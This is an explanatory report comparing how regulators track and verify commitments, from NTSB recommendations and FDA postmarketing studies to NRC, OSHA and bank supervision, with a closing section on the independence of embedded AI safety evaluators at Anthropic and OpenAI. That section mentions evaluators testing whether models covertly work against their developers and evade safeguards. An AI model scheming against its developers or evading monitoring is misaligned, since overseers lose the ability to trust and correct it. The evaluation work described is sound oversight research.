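Studies labeled "submitted" count as open, although the next move may be FDA's. When consultants began reviewing the studies that were open in September 2007, FDA listed 14 percent of them as submitted and 7 percent as delayed. Blaming companies for the whole backlog would therefore have been wrong for perhaps one study in seven.

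The law requires an annual public report on these studies (FDA 2024, *Federal Register*). However, the website shows fulfilled and released items for no more than a year, so someone who visits later cannot tell from the list whether a missing study was completed or excused. RAPS (2024), a membership association for specialists in medical regulation, reports that 798 drug and biological product applications had open studies on 30 September 2022. Each application can carry several studies, so the number of open studies could be much higher.

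### Recommendations that become a plan at nuclear weapons sites

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) advises the Secretary of Energy on safety at the sites where the United States makes and maintains its nuclear weapons. It issues recommendations, and the Department of Energy (DOE) turns the ones it accepts into its own commitments. In *Department of Energy Response to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2023–1* (2024), the Secretary accepted a recommendation on moving materials safely within sites, answered each part and named the official responsible. After accepting a recommendation, DOE writes an implementation plan, which the DNFSB describes as the actions or commitments needed to resolve the problem. DOE sends the Board evidence as it completes them.

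Status has two levels. DOE reports on the actions, and the Board decides whether to close the recommendation. The two statuses can differ greatly, as they did for Recommendation 2019-1. That recommendation concerned accident scenarios without adequate safety controls at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads.

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) had 69 actions in its plan. By the end of September 2022, it counted 64 as complete and expected to finish the rest within a year. A year later it had completed 68 and had moved the last into the following fiscal year. In January 2024 DOE notified the Board that all 69 were done, but the Board kept the recommendation open for about another year. According to DOE, the Board dropped the annual status briefing in June and asked instead for a briefing on a review of whether the actions had worked. DOE reports that it gave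 this briefing in December and that the Board closed the recommendation in a letter of 30 January 2025.

Conversely, a regulator can close a recommendation before the operator has completed every commitment. Fletcher reported in the trade newsletter *NS&D Monitor* that the Board closed a recommendation from 2000 on stabilising nuclear materials because DOE had "adequately addressed" its concerns. The Board's letter cited 47 of the plan's 50 commitments, presumably those that DOE had completed. The Board was judging whether the original danger had been dealt with, which was possible even with a few tasks unfinished.

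DOE and the Board report progress separately for each recommendation in their published plans, letters and annual reports. For example, DOE had completed 11 of 17 milestones for Recommendation 2020-1, on its nuclear safety rules, before October 2024. A total of milestones across plans would mean little, since one milestone might be a memo and another a new regulation.

### National aviation authorities and their auditors

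The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well governments oversee aviation. The "operator" here is a state, acting through its aviation authority. Auditors work through a long list of protocol questions. One is whether the authority makes sure airlines train their pilots to use collision-avoidance equipment, and the evidence includes sample training manuals and records. If the answer is "not satisfactory", the state draws up a corrective action plan. ICAO therefore tracks both its own finding and the state's promise to fix it.

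ICAO's system comes closer than the other three to a register in which each party makes its own entries. A state reports progress on its plan online and enters its own assessment of each audit question. In its training slides, *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2023), ICAO tells officials to look first at a separate area labelled "Status of Implementation by ICAO". A state can therefore claim to have fixed a problem without changing ICAO's finding.

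To change that finding, the state has to satisfy ICAO's reviewers, who may examine documents remotely or send a team. According to Poland's Civil Aviation Authority, a visiting team collects evidence that the state has carried out its corrective actions, and ICAO validates that evidence at headquarters. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that Nigeria scored 70.12 percent for effective implementation in a 2023 audit and that a team arrived to check its corrections in April 2026. In the two and a half years between, Nigeria could have correctly reported that it had fixed a fault before any on-site check confirmed it.

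Poland had an audit of all areas in 2008 and a narrower one in 2018, and it expects the next in 2028, so checks between audits matter a good deal. ICAO conducted 97 audit and monitoring activities from 2022 to 2024. Even if each had covered a different country, about half of ICAO's 193 member states would have had none. The total also does not show how many corrective actions are open, late or validated. The item-by-item entries are on a restricted website, so outsiders cannot compare the two assessments.

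### The four systems side by side

| System | What it tracks | Who changes the status | Evidence | What the public can see | Latest counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | A recommendation to the operator | Board members, after a staff evaluation | The recipient's letters and documents | The status of each recommendation, and both sides' reasons for some rejections | 1,143 open (September 2025). In 2025, 113 closed as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable. Overdue items not counted separately. |
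| FDA | A study the company promised or FDA required | The company reports up to "submitted". FDA decides "fulfilled" and "released". | Yearly status reports, then the final study report | Current status, with closed items shown for up to a year | 798 applications with open studies (September 2022). "Delayed" marks overdue studies. |
| DOE and DNFSB | A recommendation to DOE, and the actions DOE promises in response | DOE for the actions, the Board for the recommendation | Documents, briefings and sometimes a review of results | Plans, letters and annual reports | Recommendation 2019-1: 69 of 69 actions done, closed January 2025. Recommendation 2020-1: 11 of 17 milestones done before October 2024. |
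| ICAO | An audit finding, and the state's plan to correct it | The state for its own assessment, ICAO for the official one | Documents and site visits | Some overall scores, but not the item-by-item entries | 97 audit and monitoring activities (2022–2024), with no count of findings |

### Five hard cases

The NTSB is best at recording alternative measures. It has one label for an alternative that the recipient is planning and another for one that the recipient has completed, and the Board must agree that the alternative meets the same objective. It has rejected some, as when the FAA argued that new rules on safety management had dealt with a call for one set of standards for all commercial air tours, and the Board replied that a management system was no substitute. FDA has no such label. If it accepted a study that differed from the original plan, the status would be "fulfilled", and a reader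 would need the correspondence to learn about the change. At DOE, the question of alternatives comes up earlier, because the department chooses its own actions when it writes the plan.

The NTSB asked the Coast Guard to bring its testing of civilian staff after accidents into line with the rules for merchant mariners. The Coast Guard introduced drug tests but did not require alcohol tests. The NTSB's verdict of "unacceptable action" is fair, since a key part was missing, but the same label would apply if the Coast Guard had done nothing. DOE's count of finished actions gives a better picture of partial progress, though it treats every action as equal. A "closed" status can also hide remaining work. In 2014 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board closed a recommendation on the oversight of hazardous operations while stating that it had not fully verified one component and would continue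 to track it, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Closes Nuclear Safety Oversight Recommendation* (2014).

The NTSB distinguishes several ways a recommendation can become obsolete. "No Longer Applicable" means that new technology has removed the hazard or that the company has gone out of business. "Superseded" means that a newer recommendation has absorbed the old one. "Reconsidered" means that the recipient has persuaded the Board that the idea would not work, or that it was already complying when the recommendation arrived. FDA's "released" is less informative because it covers both studies that are no longer feasible and studies that would no longer provide useful information. If a study is no longer feasible, the safety question may be as important as ever, with no study coming to answer it.

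FDA judges delay against the original schedule, so a company cannot escape the "delayed" label by negotiating a new date. This rule is sound, but FDA looks at each phase separately and removes the label if the company is back on schedule in the next phase. If a company recruited its patients six months late but submitted its final report on the date first planned, its status would go from delayed to ongoing to submitted, and the final entry would not show the delay. At Pantex, readers have to compare two annual reports to discover that the last action slipped. The slip was short, but a register would need to keep both dates and state whether the outside body agreed to the new one. Users can search the NTSB's database by the dates of the accident, the recommendation and the closure, but not by a due date.

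Among the four, only the NTSB has a public label for a lasting disagreement. The label has a practical justification, because staff who stop writing to a recipient that won't change its position can work on something else. But it marks a dispute "closed" when the two sides are furthest from settling it. FDA has no label for a dispute, so a rejected report could remain "submitted" for a long time. ICAO's two assessments would show a dispute clearly, but only to people with access. The Department of Transportation's new procedures require its agencies to tell senior officials about any serious disagreement with the NTSB, including an impasse over costs. That should help the department's leaders, but the procedures do not require anyone to publish a list of these disagreements.

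### Labels that show who says what

All sixteen of the NTSB's status labels record the Board's view. A label reflects only how the Board reads the recipient's letters, so readers have to consult the letters themselves to learn the recipient's position. Splitting the status into separate entries, each controlled by the party whose view it records, would help more than adding a seventeenth label.

The operator's entry needs at least five values: not started, under way, complete, complete by another method, and declined. The last is important because openly refusing a request is different from claiming to have completed it. The outside body's entry should distinguish between claims the body has not examined, claims it is reviewing and claims it has rejected. It also needs separate values for accepting the original measure, accepting an alternative and withdrawing the request. A third entry should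 record whether tracking continues and, if it has ended, why. The original and current due dates belong beside these entries.

Two of the cases above would then look like this.

| Entry | FAA, A-21-49, end of 2025 | DOE, Pantex, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's statement | Complete | Complete (69 of 69 actions) |
| Outside body's finding | Rejected | Under review, awaiting evidence that the actions worked |
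| Tracking | Ended, no further action expected | Continues |
| Due date | None in the database | September 2023, later moved to fiscal year 2024 |

Under the existing labels, the FAA item is "closed" and the DOE item is open, although DOE was much closer to agreement with its outside body than the FAA was. A record that tracks an item part by part would also need a row for the outside body's judgement on the whole item.

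Published totals should make the same distinction. The NTSB's 125 closures in 2025 would appear as 113 that the Board accepted and 12 that it stopped pursuing.

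## How outside bodies verify that a commitment is complete

An outside body may give a completion claim the same status, such as "accepted", whether it repeated the operator's test or only filed the operator's letter. To check a single item, it can accept a signed certificate, review documents, inspect a sample, repeat a test, or wait to see whether the fix lasts. Each of these methods relies less on the operator's word than the one before it, and tends to cost more. A regulator with too many items to check individually may instead examine the operator's system for keeping its commitments, or rely on the operator's own auditors.

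### Accepting a signed certificate

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects American workplaces and cites employers for hazards, such as a saw without a guard. The employer must then make a specific repair by a set date and report it under a federal rule, 29 CFR 1903.19. According to OSHA's *Abatement Verification* (1997), the employer must certify that it has fixed the hazard within 10 calendar days of doing so. For each violation, the employer must give the date and method of the repair and state that it has informed the affected workers. OSHA expects a single sentence, such as "replaced guard on saw", to be enough in most cases. OSHA's *Sample Abatement-Certification Letter (Nonmandatory)* has a blank line for each repair, and FindLaw's copy, *Sample Abatement–Certification Letter (Nonmandatory)*, ends with a signature under a statement that the information is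 accurate.

In 1991, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that OSHA asked employers for evidence of repairs but did not require it. OSHA later acknowledged this. The auditors were also concerned that some construction companies moved equipment that OSHA had cited to another site instead of repairing it.

A certificate shows who said the hazard was fixed and when. That gives the agency someone to hold responsible, but it isn't independent evidence that the saw has a guard. OSHA therefore asks for further documentation for the most serious violations, including wilful and repeated ones. The duty to inform workers also helps, because the people who use the saw can see whether the employer's statement is true. If the employer fixes the hazard within 24 hours of the inspector identifying it, the inspector notes this in the citation and the employer doesn't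 have to send a certificate, so the record contains the inspector's confirmation without a separate claim of completion.

Certificates cost very little, so they suit large numbers of simple repairs that many people can see, but they are a poor check when only the operator can see whether a commitment has been met.

### Reviewing documents

NRC staff reviewed documents for every item at Vogtle. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) also reviews documents when it supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that back much of the American mortgage market. When its examiners find a serious deficiency, they issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a term that bank supervisors also use. According to FHFA Office of Inspector General (2018), the company's internal auditors check the repair, and the company sends FHFA a closure package documenting their work. Examiners review the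 package, do any further examination they choose, and decide whether to close the MRA.

A careful reviewer of an operator's documents can notice that the evidence covers only part of a commitment, or that the operator's method could not have produced the reported result. The reviewer is unlikely to detect a false test record or a problem that nobody wrote down. What the reviewer finds also depends heavily on who selects the documents. The inspectors at Susquehanna learned of the cracked concrete from divers' reports in the owner's files. An owner that considered the work complete would have had no reason to include those reports in a closure package.

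Reviewers can also miss problems that are apparent from the documents. In a separate audit, FHFA Office of Inspector General (2018) examined a cybersecurity MRA at Freddie Mac that FHFA had closed in 2016. Freddie Mac had submitted three repair plans, and examiners had formally raised no objection to the second and third. The auditors found that the three plans together did not address all the deficiencies. Comparing the plans with the original finding line by line should have exposed the gap without a visit to the company.

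### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors who visit a site rarely have time to look at all the equipment, so they examine some items directly and rely on the operator's account of the rest.

Vogtle Unit 4 had 364 items by the end of construction. Suppose that the operator had falsely marked 18 of them complete and that inspectors picked 60 of the 364 at random. The *hypergeometric formula* gives the chance that their sample contains exactly *k* false items. It applies whenever someone draws a sample from a fixed list without putting items back:

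P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

Here *N* is the number of items on the list (364), *K* is the number of false ones (18) and *n* is the sample size (60). C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The numerator counts the samples with exactly *k* false items, by multiplying the ways to choose those items by the ways to fill the remaining places with true ones. The denominator counts all possible samples.

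The inspectors miss the problem completely when *k* is zero, so the chance that they find at least one false item is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

The inspectors can calculate their chance of missing all 18 false items without counting the enormous numbers of combinations. Of the 364 items on the list, 304 are outside the sample, so the first false item has a 304 in 364 chance of being outside it. If it is, the second has a 303 in 363 chance of being outside too, and so on. Multiplying the 18 fractions, the last of which is 287/347, gives about 0.036. The inspectors therefore have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false item. If the list has only one false item, their chance of finding it is 60/364, or about 16 percent.

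| False items among 364 | Chance that a random sample of 60 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 18 | 96% |

A sample of this size is good at detecting widespread false reporting but not an isolated case. If all 60 items are sound, the inspectors can rule out 17 or more false items with 95 percent confidence, but 16 would still be consistent with what they saw. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a single false item, they would have to examine 346 of the 364. A single false item matters because one failure can be enough to cause an accident. Working from a shorter list, the team at Susquehanna reviewed 45 of 60 commitments, but even a random sample that large would miss a single false item one time in four.

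These figures are also correct only if inspectors recognise every false item they examine. If they recognise a false item only four times in five, the chance of detection falls from 96 to 93 percent with 18 false items, and from 16 to 13 percent with one.

Inspectors often prefer a *risk-based sample*, choosing the items where a false claim would be most dangerous or seems most likely. This is usually a better use of their time because, if they judge the risks well, they will find more false items than they would with a random sample and will have checked the equipment that matters most. But the formula no longer applies, since it assumes that every possible sample is equally likely. The inspectors are certain to examine the single false item if it is one of the 60 they consider risky, and certain to miss it if it is one of the other 304. A clean result is therefore direct evidence about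 the 60 items, but it is evidence about the others only to the extent that one trusts the inspectors' judgement of the risks.

The error rate in a risk-based sample does not carry over to the whole list. Finding six false items among the 60 riskiest would not imply that there are about 36 on the full list of 364. The Office of Inspector General of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which also supervises banks, observed this limit in a recent evaluation. *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026) draws on 15 supervisory findings that staff chose by judgement. Six came from "horizontal" reviews, which compare several banks on the same subject. In five of those six cases, supervisors took several months to close the finding after the bank submitted its evidence. The evaluation reports these delays only for the findings reviewed and does not estimate how common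 they were across all banks.

An operator that can guess which items inspectors will choose can take more care over them. One remedy is to split the sample. If inspectors chose 30 items by risk and drew another 30 at random from the remaining 334, they would still have about an 82 percent chance of finding a false item if 18 lay among those 334. They would lose some power to detect widespread problems, but they would examine the most dangerous equipment closely, and the operator could not safely neglect any item.

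### Repeating a test

Sometimes the outside body repeats the operator's test, as Fed examiners could when they tested a bank's repair themselves. Suppose a bank has corrected the software that estimates how fast its depositors might withdraw their money. An examiner would run the software on the same inputs the bank used and compare the outputs, rather than just read the bank's test results. If the outputs match, the bank reported its result accurately and the result was not a fluke.

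An examiner who repeats an operator's test can repeat the operator's mistake. If the bank's test assumes that depositors are less likely to withdraw their money than they really are, the examiner will get the same reassuring result. A different kind of test may be more informative. At Susquehanna, for example, repeating the gentler tests on the cast iron might not have revealed the faster decay that destructive testing found.

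Regulators cannot always repeat a test. Destructive testing leaves the part unusable, and other tests need the operator's equipment or a specialist whom the regulator doesn't employ. On the NRC's form for Vogtle, the reviewer instead affirms that the operator's method would give much the same result if someone repeated it. The reviewer can make this prediction from documents, without anyone running the test.

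### Waiting for sustained performance

A repair can pass every test and still fail three months later because staff return to old habits. Bank supervisors used to guard against this by waiting to see whether repairs lasted. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and, like FHFA, issues MRAs. Each OCC MRA includes a commitment from the bank's management, with a deadline and the name of the person responsible. OCC (2017) used the status "pending validation" for violations of law, which the agency then tracked separately, when examiners had verified that the bank had made its changes but too little time had passed to show that they would last. ABA Banking Journal (2017) reported that the agency already had a similar process for MRAs.

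How long to wait depends on how often the problem would appear. If a monthly control still fails at random one month in ten, three months of observation would expose the weakness only 27 percent of the time, and a full year 72 percent. Waiting therefore suits a standing duty that staff perform often. It adds little for a one-off deliverable, such as a replaced sprinkler, or for a response to an emergency that may not occur during the wait. During the wait, a bank that has done everything its supervisor asked still has an open finding on its record.

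OCC examiners may no longer keep a matter requiring attention (MRA) open to see whether a bank's improvement lasts. OCC (2026) announced a revised manual on 27 August, and under OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners must close an MRA once they have validated that the bank's corrective action is in place and effective. "Pending validation" now means only that the bank has acted and that validation is not finished, so the label has a different meaning in older records.

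If the problem returns, the OCC can issue a new MRA. It marks the new MRA as a "repeat" only if the problem recurs within three years of the earlier closure, so a later recurrence has no label connecting it to the failed repair. For lesser violations, the bank doesn't have to tell the OCC when it has corrected the problem, and examiners may not track whether it has.

The Fed has made a similar change. In October 2025, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) told examiners to close a finding as soon as the bank had fully fixed the problem, and to monitor afterwards whether the fix lasted. Six months later, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced that guidance. It says examiners should issue a new finding or take stronger action if a fix does not last, where the October guidance had said only to hold the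 bank accountable, but it drops the explicit instruction to monitor the fix. Closing findings promptly and reopening them when necessary can work as well as waiting, but only if someone checks whether the fixes last.

### The NRC's approach to voluntary commitments

Nuclear plants make more commitments than the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is willing to track. The agency mostly checks whether a plant has a reliable way of keeping its commitments, without confirming each one. The owner of Grand Gulf, a plant in Mississippi, had entered more than 36,000 commitments in its tracking system over the years. When NRC staff audited the plant, it was still tracking about 5,300 items as regulatory commitments, 77 of which were open actions.

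In *Staff and Industry Activities Pertaining to the Management of Commitments*, Callan (1998) ranked these voluntary promises third in a hierarchy of four. Legal obligations came first, followed by documents whose content and revision the NRC regulates, such as the plant's safety analysis report. Routine information with no special status came last.

The rank determines who can change the promise and what happens if the owner breaks it. An owner can change or drop a regulatory commitment through its own procedures, notifying the NRC in certain cases, but it cannot do this with an obligation. NRC (2000) endorsed an industry guideline for these procedures, which also includes suggestions for keeping a commitment traceable after the owner has carried it out. Breaking an obligation can lead to a notice of violation. If an owner breaks a regulatory commitment, the NRC can use a *notice of deviation*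 to ask the owner to explain the failure and say when it will correct it. If that does not work, the NRC can order the owner to do what it promised.

The NRC had tried stricter methods. After problems at the Millstone and Maine Yankee plants, it began a pilot programme that wrote important commitments into licences, but staff concluded that this created unwarranted administrative work. It also adapted its scheduling software to track commitments, but few staff used it. Callan therefore proposed that staff periodically sample each owner's programme instead of keeping a separate NRC list, which would duplicate the owner's.

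In 1998, NRC staff audited programmes for managing commitments at eight plants: Three Mile Island, FitzPatrick, Sequoyah, Hatch, Perry, Kewaunee, Callaway and River Bend. They found that the programmes focused on carrying out commitments on schedule, and that owners had failed to carry them out fully only in minor, isolated cases. This is good evidence that the eight owners generally kept their commitments, although Callan does not report how many commitments the auditors examined or how they chose the plants.

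The auditors found that plants differed in which statements to the NRC they treated as commitments. This weakens any check on the operator's system, because a promise the operator never enters there can lapse without leaving an overdue item for an auditor to find.

The NRC's Inspector General returned to the subject in 2011, in an audit that made five recommendations. The office was concerned that roughly 20 to 30 percent of the agency staff it interviewed did not properly understand how to use regulatory commitments. One danger was that staff would approve a change at a plant partly because of a voluntary promise that the owner could later alter without permission. The NRC calls a commitment used this way *misapplied*. The Inspector General's office closed three of the recommendations first and the last two in *Status of Recommendations* (Dingbaum, 2013).

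Recommendation 3 called for training on what commitments are and how to use them. The NRC created an online course, and the Inspector General's staff closed the recommendation after reviewing the course. Recommendation 5, which depended on the results of work under Recommendation 4, called for a tool to track commitments that were significant for safety or necessary for the NRC's approval of a change. NRC staff reviewed nine months of their own plant audits and found no misapplied commitments. A later audit found six at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, although the owner had fulfilled all six. The staff concluded that the problem was not widespread and declined to build a database, citing the thousands of items at Grand Gulf.

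The NRC instead changed its procedures so that staff would look for misapplied commitments during the audits held every three years and formally track any follow-up work. The Inspector General's staff confirmed that the new procedure existed and closed the recommendation because the procedure met its "intent". This was generous, because the recommendation was about tracking the status of the commitments themselves, and the NRC now tracks the correction of its own classification errors. The Grand Gulf figures are also a weak argument against a database, because the proposed tool would have covered only the important commitments and just 77 of the plant's items were open actions. Both closures relied on documents and did not require evidence that NRC staff now used commitments correctly.

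Checking the system takes few resources and can reveal a fault that affects hundreds of commitments at once, but this check alone is not enough to mark any particular commitment as confirmed.

### Relying on the company's own auditors

Large companies usually have an internal audit department, whose staff check the work of other departments. Fed examiners could rely on a bank's internal auditors to validate a repair if they considered the audit department effective, and in October 2025 Aiken and Williams made this the normal procedure. Examiners were no longer to do their own "duplicative" validation unless they had rated the bank's internal audit unsatisfactory.

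Guynn and Williams narrowed the policy in April 2026. Examiners must now assess the auditors' validation before relying on it. They can validate the repair themselves if the bank's audit department is ineffective or does not exist, or if the auditors have not validated the repair. The OCC has a similar rule and also lets examiners request limited extra information when they have specific concerns about the auditors' work in the area. The Fed or OCC can therefore now confirm a repair by reviewing documents alone, with both the claim and most of the evidence written by the bank's employees.

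The argument for the change is that internal auditors know the bank well and have often tested the repair already, so examiners who repeat their work have less time for serious financial risks. Slow validation can also be dangerous, because if a repair has failed and nobody checks it for months, the problem persists and may get worse. The delays the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General found suggest this was a real concern. However, the evaluators attributed those delays mainly to supervisors waiting for the next annual review, and staff also blamed the number of people who had to agree to a closure. The Fed could have fixed both problems while still testing repairs itself.

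Staffing may be part of the explanation. American Banker's *Fed memo previews big changes to bank oversight* reports that the Fed plans to cut its supervision and regulation staff by 30 percent by the end of 2026. With fewer examiners, it would have to rely more on others' work or leave findings open longer.

Michael Barr, a Fed governor and the Fed's former head of supervision, opposed the policy soon after it was introduced. In *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (Barr, 2025), he objected that banks would in effect decide for themselves when to lift a supervisor's requirement, and that examiners would not independently determine whether a bank's changes were sustainable. The April revision partly addresses the first objection by requiring examiners to assess the auditors' work, but not the second, since examiners are instructed not to test whether a repair lasts.

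Barr's main precedent was FHFA, whose examiners sometimes closed findings at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac based on the companies' internal audits. The FHFA Office of Inspector General's *FHFA Requires the Enterprises' Internal Audit Functions to Validate Remediation* (2018) criticised the agency for setting no preconditions on when examiners could use this work and giving them no guidance. The Fed does have a precondition, so its policy is stronger than FHFA's was. But a Fed official told the evaluators that supervisors review the effectiveness of a bank's internal audit roughly once every three years. An examiner could therefore rely on a favourable rating that is almost three years old, for a department that has since lost its best people. The evaluators suggested that the Fed consider more frequent reviews, without which the precondition offers much less protection than it appears to.

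## What makes the confirming body independent

The Fed can rely on a bank's internal auditors because its own examiners can reject their work, and the bank cannot send the examiners away. AI developers, by contrast, choose the outsiders who check them and negotiate what those outsiders may see and publish. Whether such an outside body is independent depends on four separate questions:

- Who appoints it, and who pays it?
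- What may it see?
- If it refuses to confirm a commitment, does anything happen to the operator?
- Can it publish its findings without the operator's permission?

| Outside body | Appointment and pay | What it may see | If it refuses | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator with legal powers, such as the NRC | The law gives it the job | The site and the operator's records | The operator may have to stop. Vogtle's reactors could not run until the NRC had accepted every item. | Publishes its own findings |
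| Auditor paid by the company | The company chooses and pays | What the contract allows | The company decides, unless someone else requires the audit | What the contract allows |
| Non-profit evaluator | The company invites it, donors pay | What the company agrees to show | Bad publicity | Depends on the agreement |
| Campaign group | Appoints itself, supporters pay | Public documents | Bad publicity | Needs no permission |

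A public agency may lack power over the operator. The NTSB could reject the FAA's claim to have completed recommendation A-21-49, but it could not make the FAA do more.

A campaign group has more freedom than any other confirming body but can see the least of what a company does. AIWI, which presses AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, can judge the text of a policy but not how the company treats an employee who uses it. Even a group with no formal tie to a company can become involved in what it judges. AIWI sent its evaluation of OpenAI's 2024 policy to the company's leaders and discussed it with them, and later called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. AIWI disclosed this contact and reported that OpenAI said it had begun revising the policy before receiving the evaluation.

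An evaluator that wants to see more has to ask the company, which can demand limits on publication in return. Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated such terms in autumn 2026.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in an essay on slowing AI development that the company would admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with access inside the company comparable to an employee's. Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would evaluate Anthropic's Claude models and try to make them misbehave. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government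 sources.

Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A consultancy of Accenture's size could survive losing one client, but a damning report from its subsidiary Faculty could hurt the joint business, even if someone else paid for the evaluation.

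On 15 October, Anthropic announced a different arrangement with Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Californian non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions, but METR may object to them publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

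Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has set the categories of permitted redaction in advance and encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Anthropic withholds architectural details because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

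Most of Anthropic's evaluators have less freedom than this. The company is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the third, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. Until then, if SecureBio's published review does not mention a problem, readers cannot tell whether SecureBio found none or Anthropic refused permission to publish it.

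Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank does not choose its examiners or sort them into tiers, and it must respond to their findings. But METR's rights come from an agreement with Anthropic. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The final terms were therefore better than METR might have got, but a later negotiation could make them worse.

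### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's pledge the day it appeared and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later the company published principles for their work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, counts seven, including one that gives developers time to fix problems before publication. That delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but if the report describes only the repaired system, readers will not learn that the original safeguard failed.

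On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work mostly concerns *alignment*, or whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, limited to agreed claims, models and periods | Two reports, after redactions |
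| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn from rewards | Records and intermediate versions of the model from that run | After redactions |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected evaluations | One report, on released models only, after redactions |
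| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | "Deep access", which neither company has defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Goodfire's role as closer to a contractor's than to an outside verifier's. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests it values its autonomy, but a company that OpenAI has considered buying is an odd choice to judge OpenAI's work.

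The non-profit Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve individual staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives, or directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

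Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information". Almost everything inside a company is non-public, so this category could cover most of the evidence. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will examine at least one. If OpenAI made a commitment about such a model, Transluce could find out whether the company had kept it but could not tell the public. The board committee will receive the full report, so somebody other than the executives will read what the public version omits.

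Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting models that scheme against their developers, accepted an unusual ban on publishing information that rests on interviews with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the records it is allowed to see or ask OpenAI for an attestation. If the relevant records were off limits and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report both facts and explain how they limit its conclusions, but it couldn't publish the engineer's account.

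The rule is reasonable in that one employee may be mistaken, while the company is answerable for an attestation, much as a plant owner is for a letter to the NRC. But employees are most useful to an evaluator when they contradict the official account, and the rule lets OpenAI keep a contradiction out of the report if Apollo cannot prove it by other means. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

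OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable. Redactions from the published reports follow a similar rule. This protection is weak because outsiders cannot check the reason for withholding material they cannot see. Apollo secured the right to describe these limits publicly, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this essential.

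### The Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

On the day Anthropic named Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what they thought credible evaluation would require. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), they called on AI companies to

- use evaluators that the companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and that take no payment contingent on their findings;
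- embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements;
- let evaluators speak freely to the board and publish findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security;
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of their funding;
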